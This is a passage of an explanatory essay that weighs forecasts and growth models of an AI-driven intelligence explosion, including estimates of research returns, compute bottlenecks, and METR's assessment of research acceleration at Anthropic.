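Some forecasters write a detailed story of future events, which gives critics many chances to prove them wrong. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of the next five years. He anticipated popular chatbots, models that reason in writing before they answer, and training runs costing $100 million or more. He expected at least one advance too late. He predicted that AI would match expert human players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero came close to doing so in 2022. He also predicted that AI propaganda would play a large part in politics, which is much harder to score.

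Kokotajlo's record is impressive for predictions made in 2021, when few people were trying to forecast AI. The predictions seem to have looked less wild to people inside OpenAI and Anthropic than to everyone else, so some of his advantage may have come from following language models early and extending trends that others ignored. Many more people follow those trends now, so he can't expect the same lead.

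*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made more numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its first year with what happened. They estimated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario, and put the overall pace at about 65 per cent of what was predicted. With data up to July 2026, they raised this estimate to about 75 per cent. Todd puts it at 70 to 90 per cent.

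The average combines very different results. The scenario predicted that AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72 per cent to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5 per cent, so the gain was less than a fifth of the one predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, reaching about $20 billion rather than $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion by September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

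How much AI speeds up AI research is the most relevant quantity for an intelligence explosion, and it was lower than the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate of what the speed-up had been in early 2025, so their figure for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original figure for the scenario's start. They were unsure of the current value of the quantity whose growth they were forecasting, because it can't simply be looked up like a test score.

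In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, though they revised their forecasts again in November 2026. Even with events running a year or two late, the scenario has been more accurate than most forecasts of the time. As Todd notes, it also described what its authors considered the single most likely course of events, which came earlier than their median forecasts. But Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, and have so far graded only the years before the scenario's intelligence explosion.

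### Company leaders and radiologists

The best-known failed prediction about AI is probably Geoffrey Hinton's. In 2016 he said, "People should stop training radiologists now," because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss because the number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023 and there is still a shortage. Those figures show that his career advice was bad, but not whether AI had become better at reading scans, which was his actual forecast. In AI research too, models could beat researchers at set tasks while companies keep hiring researchers.

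The ledger also marks as missed three predictions that company leaders made for 2025. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce. The ledger had settled five predictions by August 2026 and counted only one as correct, which was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Paul Christiano about the olympiad gold medal.

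This sounds much worse than Todd's verdict that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, partly because the ledger is a small, hand-picked collection of attention-grabbing claims, and partly because a strict deadline counts an event that comes a year late as a failure. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so Amodei was right about the direction but too early. Grades also depend on a forecast's wording. *AI 2027* predicted that coding systems would function more like employees in 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded that passage as fairly accurate, although a similar claim by Altman is marked as a failure in the ledger. A sensible way to use company leaders' forecasts is to keep the direction and add time, as Todd suggests, and to be more careful with claims as sweeping as Musk's.

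### Why a good record may not carry over

A forecaster can be right about test scores and revenue without being right about an intelligence explosion. The clearest evidence comes from a survey in which 421 people predicted AI's progress during 2025. Its organisers recruited mostly through a newsletter and social media, and half of the participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the participants' median forecasts for tests were good. They predicted 40 per cent on FrontierMath, and AI scored 40.7. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which human experts score about 1, they predicted 1.1 and AI scored 1.13. They did worse on revenue, which was almost double their forecast.

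But participants who expected such machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected them later, by a margin that could easily be chance. Since both groups predicted the year's results about equally well, those results don't show which group to believe about the long run.

Epoch AI explains that Ege Erdil and Eli Lifland could expect similar test scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will do most human work, because they disagree about what the scores mean. A model can match experts on RE-Bench without being able to take over AI research, because the test's problems come with quick, clear feedback, while real research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

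A simple case shows why early results may say little about a feedback loop. Suppose two people agree that AI's abilities will double in the next 12 months. The first expects every later doubling to take 12 months too, and the second expects each doubling to take 20 per cent less time than the one before. The second doubling should then come after 24 months according to the first person, and after

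12 + 9.6 = 21.6 months

according to the second. A delay in releasing one model could hide that difference. But by month 60 the first person expects five doublings, while the second person's sum,

12 + 9.6 + 7.68 + … = 60 months,

already contains infinitely many. Something would stop the process before then, but the two still expect completely different worlds after two years in which both forecast well. Revenue is even less informative, because it can soar without any feedback loop.

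Scoring forecasts after the fact also favours people whose usual bias happened to match the outcome. A group that always expects fast technological progress would have had a terrible record on human-level AI from 1960 to 2010 and on climate technology in the 2022 tournament, but an excellent record on AI since 2021. That excellent record wouldn't show any skill at telling fast periods from slow ones. Hundreds of resolved questions from one period don't fix this problem if a single surprise, such as how fast language models improved, decides most of them.

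Forecasters give better evidence of skill when they correctly predict which things will move fast and which won't. Todd does fairly well by this standard, since he correctly predicted rapid gains in AI's abilities and little effect on employment. *AI 2027* erred in both directions, so its numbers weren't consistently too high or too low. Larsen is right that superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, which is a reason to trust their dates for the next few AI milestones less. That record is much weaker evidence about whether progress will keep accelerating once AI does the research.

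### Can AI forecast its own progress?

Until recently, all good forecasters were human. An AI forecasting system is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that makes it search widely, consider parts of the question separately and combine several estimates. Astral Codex Ten asked one such system whether colds would become half as common in the United States by 2040. The system consulted 212 sources in five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7 per cent chance. A rival system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent.

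In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the test. Some ForecastBench questions are about data series, such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

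Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute was comparing AI in 2026 with forecasts superforecasters made in July 2024. The superforecasters had also worked mostly alone, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also listed the age of the human forecasts as a weakness.

Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying market prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether any forecasts beat the market prices that participants received with the questions. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was demonstrably better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's forecasts and the superforecasters' median came closest. So Cassi may well have matched the superforecasters, but neither clearly beat the market.

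In a more recent comparison, Metaculus puts professional forecasters and AI systems on the same questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by 0.26 points per question, far too small a lead to rule out luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' lead over the AI team was 20 points.

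The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he has since changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he points out that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026, including first. He works with a company that builds such systems. The best systems seem to be about level with the best people on standard questions, and ahead in some contests.

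AI systems may not get much further ahead of human forecasters. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how well anyone can do. Forecasting contests over the next year or two should show whether they are right.

These contests are mostly about events that will soon be decided, whereas questions about an intelligence explosion are longer-term and more complicated. Nobody can check a forecast for 2040 until then, and good results on next month's elections may not carry over. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked two systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. One answered 1 per cent and the other 2.2 per cent. Alexander didn't lose hope in the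 treaty, arguing that the question was unlike those on which the systems had proved themselves. He may be right, but anyone could use the same argument to dismiss a forecast they dislike.

Conditional questions are another difficulty, and much of the debate about an explosion depends on them. One example is whether progress will be ten times faster by 2030 if AI can do all of AI research by 2028. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best people.

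A good answer to a conditional question may not identify a cause. For example, a system might predict that AI will progress quickly if governments restrict chip sales. The restrictions might not cause the progress, since governments may impose them only when progress is already alarmingly fast. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. They can use it to test whether AI systems mistake correlation for causation, though the real world is harder to forecast than a game.

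AI progress has been the hardest subject to forecast. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem before the end of the year, and OpenAI announced a solution in September. Events given a 5 per cent chance should happen about one time in twenty, so this case alone is weak evidence of poor forecasting. Underestimating progress several years in a row is stronger evidence, although forecasters who corrected for it by always predicting faster progress would overestimate it if progress slowed.

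## What is the argument for an explosion, and where could it fail?

Nobody has a track record of forecasting what happens after AI takes over AI research, because it hasn't happened yet. Someone who trusted no forecaster would have to start from the mechanism. Chan and colleagues describe it as a loop with two parts. Better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, because they can do more of the work, do it faster and run in more copies. The larger workforce then makes better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

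The workforce could be enormous. By Chan and colleagues' estimate, OpenAI alone has the computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives

10,000,000,000,000 / 500,000 = 20,000,000 researchers

The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. It assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models and that OpenAI would stop serving its customers. But even 1 per cent of the estimated AI workforce would be far larger than the thousands of people the frontier companies now employ.

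But the loop keeps accelerating only if the workforce, however large, grows faster than discoveries get harder. A company that suddenly had ten times as many researchers would speed up once, then slow down as the easy discoveries ran out.

### A model of the loop

Most analyses adapt a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. A simple version has two quantities. S is software efficiency, meaning how much useful AI work a company gets from a fixed stock of chips. K is all the research effort that has ever gone into raising S. The model assumes that

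S = K^r

The exponent r, the returns to research effort, is the number of times S doubles each time K doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total effort quadruples efficiency. If r is ½, doubling efficiency takes four times the total effort.

After full automation, AI supplies the effort, so the amount of effort per month is proportional to S. Suppose that r is 1 and K is 1 unit. Doubling S takes 1 more unit of effort, and doubling it again takes 2 more. But by then the workforce is twice as large, so the second doubling takes exactly as long as the first. For other values of r, each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, while the workforce is still twice as large. The time for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of

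2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and progress accelerates, whereas an r below 1 makes each doubling take longer than the last, so progress slows. The first doubling in the table takes 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues' figure for how long better software currently takes to double training efficiency.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First five doublings, in months | Total |
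|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 4.5, 3.2, 2.3, 1.7, 1.2 | 13 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.5, 4.0, 3.6, 3.2, 2.8 | 18 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 22.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5, 6.1, 8.2, 11.0, 14.8 | 44 |

After five doublings, AI is 32 times as efficient, but the r = 1.2 case is only about four months ahead of the r = 1 case, a gap that would be hard to notice.

The table leaves out the jump in research effort when AI takes over. Suppose AI supplied ten times as much effort as the people it replaced, and that this made research ten times faster. Each time in the table would then be a tenth as long. Even with r at 0.7, AI would get through five doublings, nearly two years of progress at the present pace, in about four and a half months. So an r below 1 rules out lasting acceleration, but not an intelligence explosion that soon fades.

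Taken literally, the model also reaches infinity, after 16 months if r is 1.9 and 41 months if r is 1.2. Chalmers's calculation with ever faster computers had the same result. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this. He treats the infinity as a sign that factors outside the model must come to govern growth before then, just as exponential growth usually turns out to be the start of an S-shaped curve. He also shows that growth can outpace any exponential yet stay finite at every date, for example if the growth rate rises with the logarithm of S. The model is therefore useful for the first several doublings at most.

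### Matching the model to the published ones

Published versions usually have two parameters where the simple model has one. With A for software quality and E for current research effort, they assume that

rate of improvement in A = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work at the same time. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β, and in the simple model λ is 1. In general, each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

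Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, a different quantity from the usual r, which can mislead anyone comparing papers. Both are above 1 in exactly the same cases, but if λ is 1 and the usual r is 1.9, for example, Ord's r is about 1.47.

λ also strongly affects the speed of an explosion. Chan and colleagues used averages of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from three areas of AI research, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times faster than today's within about 17 months if r stays constant and no other bottleneck appears.

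But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times faster. Most versions of the model don't allow λ above 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, six months longer than with a λ of 1.40. That is still remarkably fast, but summaries of the result rarely mention λ.

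The speed-up also applies only to software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more computing power. On that assumption, if the stock of chips stopped growing, software progress ten times as fast as today's would make AI as a whole improve about five times as fast as it does now.

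### How well does anyone know r?

Chan and colleagues took their estimates of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill measured output by how fast software had improved in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. They measured input by the number of papers published in each area. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9.

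Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several published estimates with his own. The lowest, for computer chess, is from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) by Ege Erdil and colleagues. The ranges in the table don't all use the same level of confidence.

| What the estimate is about | Central r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
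| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Forethought |
| Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill's range for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

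The inputs are hard to measure because ideas spread between fields. For example, the "residual connections" used in language models came largely from computer vision, so a count of papers on language misses some of the research behind these models. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing power. Efficiency had grown at a rate of about 1.1 a year and these inputs at about 1.15, which puts r just under 1. But this measure leaves out the academic research that OpenAI drew on.

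The outputs are even less certain. Tadepalli calculates r by dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in staff at the leading companies, which is about 0.86 a year on the same kind of scale. His main source for efficiency is the falling price of running a model that reaches a given score on a science test. This gives 1.17 a year and an r of about 1.4, which is high enough for the loop to accelerate. Another source, an estimate of how much of the improvement in training would have happened without larger models, gives 0.09 a year and an r of about 0.1, at which the loop would barely start.

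Some software improvements only work at a large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, helps far more in large training runs than in small ones. Since software and computing power grew together, estimates of r may credit software with gains that also needed more chips. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. We don't understand either bias well enough to correct for it. It is reasonable to think r is probably near 1, but we can't be sure whether it is above or below.

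Having more AI is also different from having smarter AI. Ord points out that a model in which better software only means more copies describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. A million copies of a mediocre researcher may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher has. If so, gains in intelligence could contribute more than the model assumes, or extra copies could contribute less.

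### Are there enough chips for experiments?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the workforce grows a thousandfold and the stock of chips doesn't, most of the new researchers may spend their time waiting for results. Whether this stops the loop depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, each input can largely replace the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress however much the other grows.

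*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated this elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This suggested an elasticity of 2.58, so the two inputs are good substitutes and the outcome depends on r, as before.

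But the best models also grew over that decade, so an experiment close to their size took more and more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. In that case, a software-driven explosion would require progress to accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which they find fairly implausible.

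The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. The assumption may not even fit OpenAI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and experiments took the rest.

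If the truth lies between the two results, with an elasticity of exactly 1, extra researchers always help, but less than extra researchers and chips together. Ho and Whitfill estimate that chips account for about two thirds of what the companies spend on research, so a loop that adds only researchers would get a third of the usual benefit. Dividing their estimates of r by three puts them all below 1. This is the strongest quantitative objection to a lasting software-driven explosion, because it doesn't need an extreme assumption about experiments.

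A ceiling can still be high, however. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought (2025) considers an elasticity of about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would then make software progress only about 30 times faster, but a year's progress would take about 12 days. The ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. If chips and researchers count equally in the formula, lowering the elasticity to 0.5 reduces the greatest possible speed-up from about 30 times to two.

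There are three common replies to the objection about chips:

- Researchers could learn more from small experiments. They already predict some results of large training runs from much smaller ones, and a large AI workforce could get better at this.
- Better software makes experiments cheaper. This helps less if the models being tested grow at the same rate, because each near-frontier experiment then takes the same share of the chips as before.
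- The ratio of chips to researchers has already changed enormously without either becoming a hard limit. This is good evidence against a strict ceiling on raw computing power, but weaker evidence about near-frontier experiments.

Whether small experiments are informative enough is a factual question about how AI research works, and more algebra won't answer it.

### Tasks that AI can't do

If people must still do 10 per cent of research, a project can go at most ten times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly. This assumes that people work no faster and that nobody moves from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. If people do move, or if doing more of one task makes up for doing less of another, the limit is higher. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about substitution between tasks, it rises from ten to more than 300.

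In either case, the limit depends on the share of work that only people can do. An explosion doesn't require full automation as long as this share keeps shrinking quickly enough. Tadepalli therefore requires two kinds of progress. AI has to take over new tasks, or the work that only people can do will limit the rest. It also has to get cheaper at the tasks it already does, or a company will spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

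Tadepalli measures the first kind of progress with data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR tracks the "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a person when an AI succeeds at it in half of its attempts. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. He attributes a little under half of the growth in time horizons to better software, and counts only that part.

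On his central estimates, AI is taking over new tasks more than three times as fast as an explosion requires, but efficiency is growing only just fast enough. When he ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of runs. He says this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the available evidence. The more informative result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of runs. This suggests that the cost of the tasks AI can do is at least as strong a reason to doubt an explosion as the tasks it can't do, which doubters often cite.

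The result depends on the assumption that length is what makes a task hard for AI. METR's 96 tasks are mostly about software and have clear measures of success. Choosing a research direction may take an expert only an afternoon and still be beyond an AI that can complete week-long coding tasks. If a few such tasks can't be automated for reasons unrelated to length, the human share stops shrinking. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the need for chips to run experiments, which could make an explosion less likely, and AI with better research judgement than any human, which could make one more likely.

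Partial automation may produce a burst of progress that soon stalls. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two components, only one of which AI can improve. As that component improves, it accounts for a smaller share of the total cost, so further gains matter less. Some components are also close to their limits. Code that already gets half the possible performance out of a chip can only double in speed. AI progress could therefore accelerate for several months and then stall until people improve everything else.

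### Is there enough data?

Better algorithms may be of little use without new data to learn from. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet will probably grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also be unable to provide useful examples for AI that is better than they are. Cunningham and colleagues mention the researcher Beren Millidge's view that most of what looks like progress in algorithms is really progress in data, such as better filtering and better training exercises. If he is right, the loop has to produce data as well as ideas.

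AI developers have already found a way around this limit in mathematics and coding. A model produces many attempts, a computer checks them, and the model learns from the ones that work. AI research suits this method fairly well, since a program can often test whether a change makes training faster. Testing an idea in biology may require a slow and expensive experiment.

A shortage of data is therefore a weaker objection to an explosion in AI's research skill than to a later explosion in its general abilities, which many people with long timelines doubt. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, research skill could accelerate on its own. This might still improve the other abilities indirectly, for example if AI researchers discovered how to make models learn from far fewer examples.

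### How long does each round take?

Training a frontier model can take three months or more, and thinking harder doesn't make the chips run faster. Ord calls the time for one pass through the loop the "generation time". He shows that if the generation time can't fall below some fixed length, capabilities can't become infinite in finite time, however large each improvement is.

Yudkowsky's account of the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, shows how much delay matters. He says each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, slightly more than the one needed to sustain the reaction. Because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged only after a delay, the reaction doubled every two minutes. If all of them had emerged at once, it would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast with the same return per neutron.

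A fixed training time makes a large acceleration in AI harder, but doesn't prevent it. At the present rate, software efficiency grows by about two thirds of a doubling during a three-month training run. At ten times that rate, it would double almost seven times, so each new model would have to be about a hundred times as efficient as the last. Researchers would have to achieve that without any intermediate models to learn from.

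Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* replies that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so both could keep getting shorter. This works if companies use the gain to train faster. So far they have had good reason to train a better model in the same time instead. But companies in a race might choose shorter runs if these let them sooner improve the AIs that do their research. They can also improve a finished model with further training or better tools, which takes less time than training a new one. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how far either approach can go.

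### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad combines several of these doubts in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis is that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad thinks its defenders haven't justified their assumptions about growth.

The strongest form of the argument against an intelligence explosion is that sustained accelerating growth is rare, so anyone who predicts it needs very good evidence. The evidence from other technologies mostly points the other way. Good ideas get harder to find, and the slowest part of a process can hold up the rest. Chips and energy supplies have physical limits. Exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance, for example in chess. Anyone who predicts an explosion has to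 answer all of these objections, because the prediction fails if even one of them is right.

The first of them is the easiest to answer, because r already takes it into account. Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research effort had grown by about 7 per cent a year, but chip density had grown by about 35 per cent. Dividing the second by the first gives an r of about 5. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find while r stays well above 1. (That figure counts spending on equipment as well as on people, so the r for researchers alone would be lower.)

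Physical limits are a good objection to endless growth, but not to a few years of it. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a 2012 list of objections and replies, includes the computer designer Jeff Hawkins's argument that computers designing faster computers might speed up progress for a while but would eventually reach a limit. The reply given there is that physics allows enough intelligence to transform the solar system, but no calculation supports it. Still, with r at 1.9, progress becomes ten times faster after only about seven doublings of software efficiency. An explosion that compressed years of progress into months could end long before AI was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad could therefore be right about his hypothesis even if an intelligence explosion happened.

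The objection about steady gains is harder to answer. Yudkowsky describes an extreme version that he calls an "intelligence fizzle", in which performance rises only with the logarithm of the effort invested, so an AI that reinvests its gains gets almost nothing more from each round. Present-day AI shows a similar pattern. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, models gain a roughly constant number of points each time the computing power used to train them doubles.

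However, a steady gain in points can bring an exponential gain in research if each point makes researchers more productive by the same percentage. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each point has to raise research effort by roughly 15 per cent for the loop to sustain itself. They take r to be 1, which means research effort has to double whenever software efficiency does, and doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

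In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since February 2025, so this comes to only 9 per cent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the survey estimate is very likely too high. On their figures, Thorstad is right about the period they studied, but they expect the percentage to rise as models improve. The threshold also depends on r. If r were 1.9 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent, just below the survey's 9 per cent.

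Thorstad is right that the pattern in other technologies gives no reason to assume an intelligence explosion, but, as his opponents point out, none of his objections rules one out.

### What an outsider can check

Anyone who can use a spreadsheet can, in a few minutes, reproduce the doubling times, see that the outcome changes at r = 1, and find out how much a one-off jump in the workforce matters. They can also check whether a forecast of an explosion assumes full automation, a fixed stock of chips or a particular value of λ, since small changes in these assumptions can affect the forecast more than the rest of the argument does.

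Outsiders can partly check the estimates of r. Ho and Whitfill and Tadepalli have both published their code, so a reader who knows some statistics can repeat the calculations. The reader would need to know more about the field to judge whether a count of papers is a fair measure of research effort, or which improvements would have worked without larger models.

Only the companies know how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, and how much computing power their models since 2024 have needed. Only they can readily test whether a result from a small experiment holds at the largest scale. Ho and Whitfill want experiments that randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare what they discover. As a cheaper first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers,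 twice the chips, or both.

Even people with access to all of this have to rely on judgement for some of the argument. No company has had AI researchers that are better than its best people at choosing what to work on, so nobody has data on how much such researchers would achieve with the chips available. Specialists have to guess too, though their guesses are probably better than those of outsiders.

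## What has been measured so far, and who can see it?

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR, the non-profit that measures AI's time horizons, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This gave METR a long look at some of the data that AI companies usually keep private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far on whether the feedback loop has started, but most of what METR relied on is secret.

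### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic also gave them scores for unreleased models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that they didn't ask to try those models and Anthropic didn't offer.

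Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single test is only useful for a while, because early models fail almost every question and later ones get almost everything right. The index puts many tests of different difficulty on one scale, so researchers can compare an old model with a new one that took much harder tests. But the scale has no natural unit, so whether a ten-point gain near the top represents as much progress as one near the bottom depends on assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed.

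In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
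| Anthropic's models, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including secret evidence | About 2 |

METR gave two possible explanations for why the figure is lower for all developers than for Anthropic alone. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do, in which case including the competitors' models could hide some real progress.

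Forecasts also depend on whether the pace of progress changed or scores just jumped once, because a one-time jump won't necessarily happen again. In 2026 Anthropic introduced a stronger line of models called Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace. He thinks the scores of the unreleased models rule this out. A reader who redrew METR's graph, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace also fit the data quite well. Anthropic's progress had also been relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which may exaggerate the contrast with what came after.

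Release dates can mislead too. Epoch AI warns that more frequent releases can look like faster progress even when progress hasn't sped up, so it prepares its data in four different ways to check for this. For unreleased models, METR had a better date, the day most Anthropic employees could start using them.

The qualifier "well-specified tasks" also matters. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, left it out of its summary and reported simply that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The tests in the index need answers that somebody can grade, but much of research is vague. A researcher has to decide which problem is worth a month of work, notice when a good result is too good to be true, and give up on ideas that aren't working. AI may be improving at these skills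 more slowly or just as fast, but the index doesn't measure them.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident, though, that Anthropic hadn't simply started scaling up its training runs faster.

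The staff disagreed about what caused the speed-up. One researcher said that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

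A twelvefold gain for each researcher sounds incompatible with a company that is moving only twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why it may not be. She works at METR but had no part in the project and hadn't seen the unredacted report. Her reasoning goes in three steps:

- AI progress comes from both better software and more training compute. If only software progress speeds up, it has to go perhaps two to three times as fast for the total to double.
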